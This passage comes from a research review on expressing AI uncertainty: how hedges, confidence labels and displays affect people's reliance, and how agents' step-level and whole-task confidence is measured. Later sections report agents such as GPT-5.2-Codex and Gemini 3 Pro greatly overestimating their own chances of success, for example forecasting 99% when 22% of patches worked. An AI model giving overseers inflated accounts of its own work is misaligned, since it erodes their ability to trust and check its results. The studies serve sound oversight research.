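In the same three experiments, half the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. AA-Omniscience scores models by the same rule. Among participants with access to AI, payment raised the share of right answers from 7–11% to 14–17%. When participants could choose whether to see the AI's advice, those who were paid asked for it less often.

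Payment did much less to restore people's willingness to say "I don't know". In the experiment that reminded people of the payment before every question, people with AI declined to answer 8% of the questions, compared with 41% for people without it. People with AI lost about 6 cents per question on average, while those without it lost about half a cent. When money was at stake, people with AI were still nearly twice as confident (73.5 against 37.7).

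### Adding a hedge

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, varied how sure the AI sounded, which Marcoccia and colleagues did not do. In their experiment, 404 people in the United States answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four questions and wrong on four. For two of these groups, half the answers opened with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like…"). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a plain one.

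People answered 63.9% of the questions correctly when they saw the AI's answers without hedges, 67.9% with impersonal hedges, 72.8% with first-person hedges and 74.2% with no AI at all. First-person hedges recovered most of the accuracy that people lost by using an unreliable AI. The gain came from questions the AI got wrong, where people's accuracy rose from 33.0% to 47.8%.

Only the first-person group did significantly better than the group with plain answers. But the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in accuracy, so the result is weak evidence for writing "I'm not sure" instead of "it's not clear". First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again (2.91 on a five-point scale, against 3.25 for plain answers). Like raters' dislike of hedged text, this gives developers a reason to leave hedges out.

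Small changes in wording can greatly affect whether people rely on an answer. When Zhou and colleagues tested reply openings, 52% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 80% relied on one that began "I'm pretty certain it's". The test had only 25 participants, so the gap amounts to seven people.

### What readers can't tell from an explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well a model's answers convey its internal confidence to readers. They showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, with the models' explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models' own confidence, taken from token probabilities, distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The readers' judgements had an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.60,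 and readers mostly trusted the multiple-choice answers too much.

Longer explanations made this worse. The team had the models write long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short ones (24 to 34 words), or just a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". People's confidence rose with length, but their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones did not (AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement). *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, similarly found that written reasoning made people more likely to follow wrong suggestions, while highlighting parts of the text had no significant effect.

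Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence. They kept only the judgements in which a "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" explanation happened to match that confidence. In this subset, people's calibration and discrimination improved, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not.

This seems to be because participants had no better information than the model's answer. They chose that answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Kim and colleagues' participants could look things up, which may be why hedges improved their answers. A traveller who is told that a baggage fee is uncertain also needs the airline's fee page to check it.

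In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), some participants who trusted a chatbot accepted its answers without using the fact-checking tools available to them. A warmer conversational style also made people more inclined to side with the chatbot when other sources contradicted it.

### Where the uncertainty appears

An interface can show doubt about a whole answer, about each step of the reasoning, or about each word. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared all three with a plain display. They used the same kind of medical questions as Kim and colleagues, again with an AI that was right half the time. Their 192 participants, 48 in each group, saw the same answers from GPT-4o-mini. What changed was the display:

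| Display | What people saw | Main difference from the plain display |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | A bar showing one uncertainty score | Less confidence in their own answers |
| Relations between claims | A diagram of the main claim and the points for and against it, each with a score | Less outside checking, and less confidence in their own answers |
| Single words | Red shading, darker where the model gave a word a lower probability | More agreement with the AI |

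With word-level shading, people agreed with the AI 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% with the plain display. With the diagram, people opened a link on 31.8% of questions, down from 55.7%, and searched the web on 24.7%, down from 34.2%. The researchers suggest that people used the diagram instead of checking elsewhere. No display significantly changed how many questions people got right.

These effects may not come from the level of detail alone. The three displays also used different graphics and different methods of estimating uncertainty, and a diagram of an argument may reassure people regardless of the scores it shows. The researchers also did not correct the model's scores for overconfidence, and corrected scores might have led to better decisions.

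In a much larger experiment, reported in *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 people in the United States one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers carried a "high" or "low" confidence label, some a percentage (85% or 30%), and some a list of sources, with or without matching language. These indicators had small effects on how accurate people thought the answer was and how much they trusted the chatbot, and the effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of the medical answers whichever indicator they saw.

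One obstacle is that "confidence" means different things to different people. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or a measure of how closely the answer followed its source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Someone who reads a confidence label this way would have a reason to skip the check that the label was meant to guide.

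### Lower reliance and better reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. A hedge that makes people reject everything more often lowers reliance without necessarily improving it. On yes-or-no questions, the condition for an improvement is simple. Suppose a share a of the hedged answers is right, and the hedge lowers acceptance of right answers by d_R and of wrong answers by d_W. The change in people's accuracy on those questions is

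$$(1-a)\,d_W-a\,d_R$$

which is positive only if

$$\frac{d_W}{d_R}>\frac{a}{1-a}$$

To help when half the hedged answers are right, a hedge only has to reduce people's reliance on a wrong answer more than on a right one. When 90% are right, the reduction has to be nine times as large for a wrong answer as for a right one.

Random hedges could help in Kim and colleagues' experiment because only half of the hedged answers were right. Among people shown impersonal hedges, a hedge lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 15.2 points and of right answers by 11.7. Hedges with that effect improve people's accuracy if fewer than about 57% of the hedged answers are right. For first-person hedges, the same calculation gives a limit of roughly 70%. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, random hedges of either kind would make their answers worse.

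Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how people respond to hedges that are not random. In their puzzle task, a person tells an AI which piece to place on a board that the person can't see, and the AI reports what it did. They showed recorded moves to 210 people in the UK and asked whether they would accept each one. About 36% of the moves were right.

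The AI's usual messages often just repeated the instruction, and people accepted 78% of its wrong moves and 79% of its right ones. When the messages also precisely described the piece the AI had placed, people accepted only 57% of wrong moves, while their acceptance of right moves barely changed. The researchers then used the known answers to add hedges to the messages for about half of the wrong moves. People accepted 36% of wrong moves with these hedges added, close to the 30% accepted by people who could see the board.

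A real system doesn't have the correct answers, so another group saw hedges based on the model's own uncertainty. The model assigned a probability to each available piece, and a hedge appeared when the entropy of those probabilities exceeded 1.34 nats. Of the 42 moves hedged under this rule, 29 (69%) were wrong. Hedging at random would have done almost as well, because nearly two-thirds of all moves were wrong.

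These hedges lowered acceptance of the wrong moves they marked from 57% to 41%, and of the right moves from 87% to 49%. In the formula, the gain from accepting fewer wrong moves is 0.69 × 16, or about 11 points, and the loss from accepting fewer right moves is 0.31 × 38, or about 12. The differences from the group with descriptions alone were not statistically significant, so the hedges may not have done harm, but there was no sign that they helped.

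The table compares acceptance of right and wrong outputs across the three experiments. A larger gap means better reliance.

| Experiment and condition | Right accepted | Wrong accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: plain answers | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 |
| First-person hedges on half the answers | 90.2% | 52.2% | 38.0 |
| Villavicencio and colleagues: plain display | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 |
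| Word-level shading | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 |
| Poelitz and colleagues: usual messages | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| With a precise description | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| With a description, and hedges on known errors | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| With a description, and hedges from the model's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 9.9 |

Word-level shading raised acceptance of right and wrong answers by almost the same amount, so people were no better at telling the two apart. A developer who tracked only overall agreement could miss this, and might count the shading as a success or, if they wanted more caution, a failure.

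### Learning to read an AI's confidence

People can learn to correct for an AI that is always too sure, if they find out quickly when it is wrong. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people each judged 50 times whether an AI had correctly picked the more common colour in a cloud of dots, and saw the outcome after every judgement. The colours were equally common, so people could do better than chance only by learning how the AI's stated confidence related to its results.

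Li and Steyvers modelled how a person turns a stated confidence c into a perceived chance v that the AI is right:

$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v}=b+w\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its stated confidence. The average starting values were b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. With those values, a person reads a stated confidence of 10% as about 29%, 50% as about 65% and 90% as about 89%, so people began by trusting an unsure AI too much.

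People judged an overconfident AI correctly 55% of the time in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten. They did about as well with an underconfident AI. In a fourth condition, the AI was more likely to be wrong when it was more confident. Participants' accuracy rose only from 42% to 69% in that condition, and 44% of them never learned the pattern.

The conditions were unusually favourable. The AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer could have used it to tell them apart 97% of the time, and few real models come close. A traveller who books two trips a year also won't get 50 quick corrections. Someone who handles bookings all day might, if the company tells them which ones went wrong. But like rescaling, experience helps only if the AI's confidence already separates right answers from wrong ones.

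### Lessons for interfaces

The best-supported lesson is to have the system state exactly what it did. "Booked Porto to Lisbon, 2 June, 9:40, one checked bag" lets a traveller who lives in Madrid see that the route is wrong, while "I've booked your flight" doesn't. In the puzzle experiment, such descriptions helped people reject wrong moves with almost no increase in rejections of right ones, and the system didn't have to estimate its uncertainty. This works only when the person knows what they asked for.

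Stating assumptions may help for a similar reason. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several prompts meant to make people think before accepting an AI's plan for a writing task. People prompted about the plan's assumptions missed errors least often, and those given "what if" prompts missed them most often. This was the only significant difference between any two prompts.

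Before adding hedges, a developer should find out what share of the outputs to be hedged are wrong. If that share is only slightly higher than among the other outputs, the hedges are likely to do about as much harm as good. User tests should also report separately how often people accept right outputs and how often they accept wrong ones, because overall agreement or trust can't show whether reliance improved.

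When an AI system warns that it may be wrong, it should also give people an easy way to check the answer. Kim and colleagues found that people ran their own web search for 34% of the answers with first-person hedges, compared with 23% of the unhedged answers in the same group. Long explanations are a poor substitute for an easy way to check, since they raised people's confidence without helping them judge the answer.

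The evidence on showing a confidence score is mixed. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that it helped people follow the AI when it was right and resist it when it was wrong, although they still tended to follow wrong advice. Villavicencio and colleagues found no such benefit. In a survey of 1,000 US chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, 79% said it was important to know when an AI is unsure about health advice, yet asking the AI for a confidence rating was among the least common ways to check an answer. If a score is useful, the interface should probably show it without users having to ask.

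Other common advice is based more on opinion or preference. Villavicencio and colleagues recommend choosing the level of detail according to the behaviour a designer wants, but this is their interpretation of one experiment in which the displays differed in several ways. Most of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages to labels, and they wanted an explanation of where the number came from and excerpts from sources beside the claims they support. These ideas are reasonable to test, but people's preferences are a poor guide to what improves their decisions.

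A single way of expressing uncertainty may not suit everyone. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that people who trusted an AI more were more likely to follow its wrong advice, while those who trusted it less were more likely to reject its right advice. The same hedge could therefore help a trusting user but lead a wary one to reject a good answer.

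## How uncertainty builds up over an agent's steps

A booking agent may take 20 steps before it pays for a ticket, and a mistake at any of them can spoil the booking. If each step is right 95% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is

$$0.95^{20}\approx 0.36$$

An agent that is right 95% of the time at each step has only about an 8% chance of getting 50 steps in a row right. So an agent can look reliable at every step and still fail most of its tasks. To get 20 steps in a row right 90% of the time, it would need to be right about 99.5% of the time at each one. These figures assume that steps fail independently and that a single wrong step ruins the task, but both assumptions are often false for real agents.

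### Calibrated steps and uncalibrated tasks

Even perfect calibration at every step doesn't guarantee a calibrated figure for the whole task. Lin and colleagues show this with an agent that must succeed at two steps, where one fair coin flip decides both outcomes. Suppose both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails. Each succeeds half the time, so an agent that reports 50% for each is calibrated. Multiplying the two figures gives 25%, but the agent completes the task 50% of the time.

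Now suppose the first step succeeds if the coin lands heads and the second succeeds if it lands tails. The agent's 50% estimate is still calibrated at each step and the product is still 25%, but the agent never completes the task.

The product leaves out the correlation between the steps. If the steps succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, then

$$\Pr(\text{both succeed})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

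The last term is the covariance, which equals ρ/4 for the coin. It adds 25 percentage points when the outcomes always match (ρ = 1) and subtracts 25 when they never match (ρ = −1).

With more than two steps, correlations between pairs are no longer enough to determine the chance that all the steps succeed. Multiplication works if each factor is the chance that a step succeeds given that every earlier step succeeded. In the coin example, the factors are ½ and 1 when the outcomes match, and ½ and 0 when they alternate. These conditional chances are hard to measure late in a task, because few runs get that far without an error. If steps are independent and 95% reliable, about 38 of 100 runs reach the 20th step without an error.

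When errors are positively correlated, as when one error leads to another, multiplying the accuracies of the individual steps underestimates the chance of a run with no errors. This is because the errors gather in the same runs and leave more runs with none. Lin and colleagues measured this on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. They counted a step as correct if it didn't lengthen the route to the goal, which an expert planning program calculated. For the small open model Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the accuracies of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance of no wrong step, while the measured rate was 62%.

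If the product of an agent's reported confidences is far too high, the more likely cause is overconfidence at the individual steps. An agent that reports 98% confidence in steps that are right 95% of the time will calculate a 67% chance of getting all 20 steps right, instead of 36%. In a separate test with chains of four unrelated questions, Lin and colleagues found expected calibration errors (ECE) of 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers. Multiplying the confidences gave errors of 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains.

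### Retries and repairs

Multiplying the steps' success rates also assumes that every failed step is final, but agents often repeat a failed search or go back and correct a mistake. If the booking agent notices every error and can retry each step once, with the same 95% chance of success, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time, and the chance of completing all 20 rises from 36% to 95%. If it notices only half its errors, the chance is 59%. An agent's ability to detect errors therefore matters about as much as its accuracy.

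Repairing errors also takes time and steps. Agents in the ALFWorld runs had at most 50 steps. When Qwen3.5-9B made an error, it got back to where it had been in about 60% of cases but completed the task in only 10% of the runs with an error. The older Llama-3.1-8B recovered its position about as often and completed the task in 8% of such runs. Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to the steps spent undoing the damage. The first error came about a third of the way through a run for Qwen and a fifth of the way for Llama, and both models reported an average confidence of about 85% in the wrong action.

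Multiplying the conditional chances of success works if a step counts as successful whenever the task can still be completed after it. A repairable error is then not a failure. But nobody can observe during a run whether a step was successful in this sense. A wrong departure city, for example, is repairable only if the agent will notice it before paying, which is part of what the overseer wants to predict.

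### Adding up uncertainty turn by turn

The total uncertainty that Oh and colleagues define, described in words earlier, is a sum over turns. Let A_i be the agent's action at turn i and O_i the observation it gets back. The state E_i holds the record of the conversation, which the agent can read, and the company's database, which it can see only through its tools. For a run of T turns, the total uncertainty is

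$$U_{\text{total}}=U(E_0,O_0)+\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[U(A_i\mid E_{i-1},O_{i-1})+U(O_i\mid A_i,E_i)\right]$$

where E₀ is the task and O₀ the opening request. The sum is exact if U is entropy.

The terms for observations are especially hard to estimate, because the agent's model didn't produce the replies. When Oh and colleagues had a second model play the customer, the two models gave markedly different estimates of how surprising the customer's messages were.

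Another problem with the sum is that no term can be negative. Suppose the traveller's "early June" is equally likely to mean any of four dates, and the agent asks which one. The reply has an entropy of 2 bits before it arrives, so the question adds 2 bits to the total. An agent that guessed a date with complete confidence would add nothing, even though asking is what lets an agent book the right date.

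Oh and colleagues therefore propose treating actions differently by type. Questions and look-ups would lower the total uncertainty by the amount of information they provide about the original request, as long as they are consistent with the facts on record. Private reasoning, changes to the database and final reports would add to it as before. In the example, the traveller's reply would subtract up to 2 bits. The proposal is still a sketch, and it depends on estimating information gain, which is hard to do for free text.

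Their experiment tested simpler scores on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. They ran GPT-4.1 and the open model Kimi-K2.5 once on each of 114 retail and 114 telecom tasks, and averaged three scores over the agent's turns. Two came from token probabilities: the average negative log-probability of the chosen tokens, and the entropy over likely tokens. The third was the agent's stated confidence. The table gives each score's AUROC for separating successful runs from failed ones.

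| Model and tasks | Success rate | Negative log-probability | Token entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 51% | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 52% | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 45% | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 97% | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

Most of these figures are only a little better than chance, and two are slightly worse. Only GPT-4.1's telecom scores had a statistically significant correlation with success. Kimi's telecom figures are based on about four failed runs, so they are weak evidence. On the telecom tasks, average uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones, so growing confidence did not indicate that a run was going well.

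Averaging confidence across steps can also hide the one step that matters. If an agent reports 95% confidence at 19 steps and 30% at the other, the average is still about 92%. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) defines two alternatives, the confidence at the last step and the lowest confidence at any step. In this example, the lowest is 30%, and the last is 95% unless the doubtful step came at the end. Taking the lowest suits tasks that a single failure would ruin, but it can flag an error that the agent has already fixed.

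### Doubt inherited from earlier decisions

An agent may be sure of its current step only because it no longer questions an earlier one. Suppose the booking agent can't tell whether the traveller is leaving from Madrid or Porto, picks Porto at random, and finds one obvious best flight from there. If it were asked repeatedly to choose a flight from Porto, it would choose the same one every time. But if the whole task were rerun many times, about half the runs would end with a flight from Madrid.

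Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, separate these two kinds of doubt. They write the uncertainty of the decision y_t at step t, given the task x, as

$$H(y_t\mid x)=H(y_t\mid y_{1:t-1},x)+\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}I(y_t;y_i\mid y_{i+1:t-1},x)$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains once the earlier decisions are fixed. The sum is the uncertainty inherited from those decisions. In the example, the first term is 0 and the sum is 1 bit, so a method that measures only the current step would find no uncertainty.

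Calculating the inherited part exactly would mean following every possible branch of the task, so UProp estimates it by sampling. In each of ten complete runs, it draws ten possible decisions at every step and picks one to continue from. A step passes on little uncertainty if its ten decisions are nearly identical, and more if they differ widely.

Duan and colleagues compared UProp with seven single-answer methods, whose scores they averaged over the steps. On tasks in a Linux operating system, UProp had an average AUROC of 0.771 across five models, compared with 0.748 for the best other method. On StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several look-ups, the figures were 0.628 and 0.593. Removing the inherited part on the Linux tasks lowered the AUROC by 4 to 7 points, depending on the model. The inherited part also made up most of the total after the first few steps, partly because the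 formula adds another inherited term at every step.

With the default settings, the method requires about 500 sampled decisions and ten complete runs for a five-step task. That may be acceptable for a test in a simulator, but a travel company couldn't use the method on a real booking, because the ten runs would buy ten tickets.

### Links between steps

UProp treats a run as a sequence, although a step may depend heavily on something much earlier and hardly at all on the step just before it. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Sequence to Structure*, represent the run as a graph. Each reasoning step, tool call, message or result is a node, and seven kinds of link connect it to earlier ones. A link can mark, for example, that a step repeats an earlier action, continues a line of reasoning, or responds to an error message. Their method, RUPA, then scores the uncertainty of step t as

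$$R_t=U_t+0.7\,G_t+0.3\,m_t$$

U_t is the uncertainty of the step itself, estimated from token entropy for the agent's own text and from signs such as an empty result for tool calls. G_t is a weighted average of the uncertainty passed on through the links, and m_t is an average over all earlier steps that gives older steps less weight.

More worrying links get higher weights. Repetition has a default weight of 0.95, compared with 0.35 for simply coming next. So if the booking agent runs the same fare search a third time after two empty results, much of the doubt from those searches carries over, even if the agent writes the new search with complete confidence.

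Across three sets of agent tasks, RUPA had the highest average AUROC for each of the six open models that Ma and colleagues tested, 1 to 5 points above the next-best method. It scored lower than other methods in some individual comparisons, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B on τ²-bench, where UProp scored 0.716 and RUPA 0.577. The links themselves seem to help, since the average AUROC with MiniMax-M2.7 fell from 0.718 to 0.681 when random links replaced the real ones. RUPA also did better than the other methods on unfinished runs of the same model, which matters if an overseer wants to step in before a run ends.

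The choice of model mattered more than the choice of method. Plain token entropy had an average AUROC of 0.806 with Gemma4-31B, higher than RUPA's with any of the other five models. Developers should therefore test a simple score on the model they plan to use before building something more elaborate.

### Calibration at checkpoints

Scores like RUPA's rank runs by risk but don't give a probability of success. To get one, we can ask the agent at every step how likely it is to complete the task. We can then check these forecasts against the final outcomes. Lin and colleagues do this with trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE), which treats each step as a checkpoint and applies ordinary ECE to all the forecasts from all the runs. The only label it requires is the final outcome of each run, so nobody has to judge whether individual steps were right.

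Pooling the checkpoints can hide large errors. Suppose an agent forecasts 70% in 100 runs at step 1, and 90 of them succeed. It also forecasts 70% in 100 runs at step 6, and 50 of them succeed. Success followed 140 of the 200 forecasts, so the pooled error is 0, although the forecasts were 20 points too low at step 1 and 20 points too high at step 6. Lin and colleagues therefore also report the signed gap at each stage, which is the average forecast minus the success rate.

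Qwen2.5-32B first answered 300 HotpotQA questions, taking up to six steps on each. Its TC-ECE was 0.125. It was underconfident by 17 points at the first step and overconfident by 32 at the sixth. Rescaling all its forecasts with a single curve reduced the TC-ECE to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more of the same questions correctly but was overconfident throughout, by 24 points at early checkpoints and 61 at late ones, though there were only 13 late checkpoints.

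The drift was also large on the longer ALFWorld tasks. Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts were 12 points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. Llama-3.1-8B's were 30 points too high at the start and 83 points too high at the end. Both models were most overconfident late in a run, when the agent had few steps left to recover.

Lin and colleagues tested whether the forecasts added anything by comparing them with a baseline that uses only the step number. For each step, the baseline gives the share of other runs reaching that step that went on to succeed.

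| Model and task | TC-ECE, stated forecast | TC-ECE, step number | AUROC, stated forecast | AUROC, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.650 | 0.009 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

On ALFWorld, the step number predicted success clearly better than the agents' forecasts on both measures. Successful runs tended to finish early while failing ones continued towards the 50-step limit, so a run that reached step 40 was more likely to fail, but the agents didn't lower their forecasts enough to reflect this. Llama's AUROC of 0.293 means its forecasts tended to be higher in runs that failed. On HotpotQA, the differences weren't statistically reliable for Qwen. Gemini's forecasts ranked runs better than the step number, which had an AUROC of 0.495, but they were much worse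 calibrated.

The baseline had an advantage in calibration because it learned from past outcomes and the agents' forecasts didn't. Using past outcomes to rescale Llama's forecasts brought their TC-ECE below 0.001, but their AUROC was then 0.498, about the same as chance. The rescaled forecasts were almost the same for every run, so they were calibrated but useless for telling which runs would succeed, like the system that reported 60% for every answer. The long tasks also involved only two fairly small models, and stronger ones may do better. Even so, a developer can build the step-number baseline from ordinary logs, so an agent's forecast is worth showing to an overseer only if it adds information that the baseline lacks.

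Confidence in single steps doesn't reveal the problem either. On ALFWorld, both models' confidence in their current action was too low at all stages, while their forecasts for the whole task became far too high. Raising or lowering both kinds of estimate by the same amount would make one of them less accurate.

### Learning from the whole trajectory

A calibrator can also learn from past runs which patterns of confidence tend to come before failure. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, do this with Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), which reduces the token probabilities of a complete run to 48 numbers. These cover how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, the first and last steps, and simple facts such as the number of steps. A logistic regression, the kind of formula the simplest probes use, turns these numbers into a probability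 of success. Because it has so few weights to learn, it can be trained on a few hundred labelled runs, while neural networks gave less stable results with that little data.

The table compares HTC's more selective version, which drops uninformative features, with the agent's stated confidence on three sets of questions. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Questions | ECE, stated | ECE, HTC | AUROC, stated | AUROC, HTC |
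|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

HTC improved both calibration error and AUROC each time, but by very different amounts. On Humanity's Last Exam, it nearly eliminated the calibration error but raised AUROC by only 3 points. HTC probably learned mainly that the agent usually fails that exam, and much less about how to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

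Features from the first and last steps were most often the strongest single predictors. None of the four groups of features was enough alone, so HTC does more than count steps. This matters because the length of a finished run can itself indicate whether it succeeded. In the HotpotQA experiment by Lin and colleagues, three-step runs succeeded 77% of the time, while runs that hit the six-step limit succeeded 13% of the time.

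An HTC calibrator works better on tasks similar to those it was trained on than on different ones. One trained on SimpleQA had an ECE of 0.070 on HotpotQA, slightly better than one trained on HotpotQA (0.082). On GPQA its ECE was 0.304, three times that of one trained on GPQA. Zhang and colleagues also trained a general calibrator on seven sets of questions and tested it on GAIA, whose tasks require planning and tools. The general calibrator had a better ECE than one trained on GAIA (0.118 against 0.142) but a worse AUROC (0.647 against 0.686). Its Brier score was 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 that always predicting 50% would score.

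HTC produces a confidence figure, while TC-ECE is a way to score such figures. Lin and colleagues left HTC out of their experiments, so its calibration at their checkpoints is unknown. HTC also needs access to token probabilities. Zhang and colleagues scored finished runs, and argue on theoretical grounds that the same features can work on unfinished ones. A travel company could use a score for finished runs to choose which bookings to review, but to hold back a doubtful payment it would need a reliable score from the steps before the payment.

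## Agents' forecasts of their own success, and how reviewers can use them

A company that uses agents needs to know which results it can accept without checking them. One easy way to find out is to ask the model for the probability that the task will succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested such forecasts in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, using real software work where automated tests show whether the agent succeeded.

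### Forecasts before, during and after the work

The team drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software that average 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each wrote a patch (a code change) for every task. A second agent, running on the same model, forecast the chance of success. Before the work began, it could read the task and the existing code but not run anything. During the work, it saw a record of the first 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch and was told either to review it or to look for bugs.

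The table gives each model's average forecast, with the AUROC in brackets.

| Model | Patches that worked | Forecast before the work | Ordinary review afterwards | Bug-finding review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

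Every average forecast was far too high, and most errors were overestimates. Across all methods, 62% of forecasts for failed patches were 70% or higher, while only 11% of forecasts for working patches were below 30%.

For all three models, forecasts made before the work began ranked the tasks slightly better than an ordinary review did, although the forecaster had less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one task, which was to add a dark-mode option to the web browser qutebrowser, the agent initially forecast a 45% chance of success because it wasn't sure of the exact name of a setting. A reviewer that saw the tidy finished patch gave it an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

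The differences in ranking could still be due to chance. The 95% interval for GPT's AUROC is 0.50 to 0.75 for forecasts made before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 for those made after it. The intervals are wide because each model produced only 22 to 35 working patches.

The agents' forecasts fell as they worked. Claude's average dropped from 58% at the first checkpoint to 37% and then 17%, GPT's from 67% to 47%, and Gemini's from 87% to 67%. But the forecasts fell about as much for patches that eventually worked as for patches that failed, and Claude's fell slightly more for the ones that worked (46 points, against 38 for failures). An overseer who stopped runs after a sharp drop would therefore have been about as likely to stop a good run as a bad one. Gemini was a partial exception, because its forecasts became somewhat better at separating successes from failures, with AUROC rising from 0.49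 to 0.64 by the halfway point.

Claude's average forecast was back at 61% when the reviewer saw the finished patch without the record of the work. The same model can evidently give very different forecasts for the same task, depending on what it reads.

### Telling the reviewer to look for bugs

Telling reviewers to look for bugs lowered their average forecast by 12 to 15 points and reduced the calibration error (ECE) of every model, for example from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT. These reviews took nearly twice as many steps and cost $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23. In the best cases, they found the actual fault. One patch that failed was a one-line fix for the Open Library website. An ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success, while the bug-finding reviewer noticed that a later function would drop the new field and gave it 25%.

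When most patches fail, lowering every forecast by the same amount also improves calibration, but it doesn't help anyone tell working patches from failed ones. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far forecasts dropped for each group. GPT's forecasts dropped almost equally, by 11 points for working patches and 12 for failed ones. Rescaling GPT's ordinary forecasts to fit its track record reduced the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the more expensive review.

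The instructions seem to have made the other two models' forecasts somewhat more informative. Gemini's forecasts fell by 5 points for working patches and 18 for failed ones, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16, though neither difference was statistically significant.

When all three models made the same prediction, they were usually wrong. Before the work began, they agreed on whether an attempt would succeed or fail for 87% of the tasks, and 13% of those shared predictions were right. With the bug-finding instructions, they agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those predictions were right. Favouritism towards their own work doesn't explain the models' overconfidence. In a small test with 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own.

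### Evidence from other tasks and models

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) had already tested older models. Ten OpenAI and Claude models worked through 499 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an earlier benchmark, and forecast their own success after every tool call. All ten were overconfident, and models with a reasoning budget did no better than those without one.

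The Claude Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked, the opposite of what Kaddour and colleagues saw in a later study. One possible reason is that the Sonnet models forecast their own success as they worked, whereas in the later study a separate agent read the record. The Sonnet models at first got better at ranking tasks by likelihood of success, because their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve. Their ranking then got worse as their confidence slowly rose on tasks they would fail.

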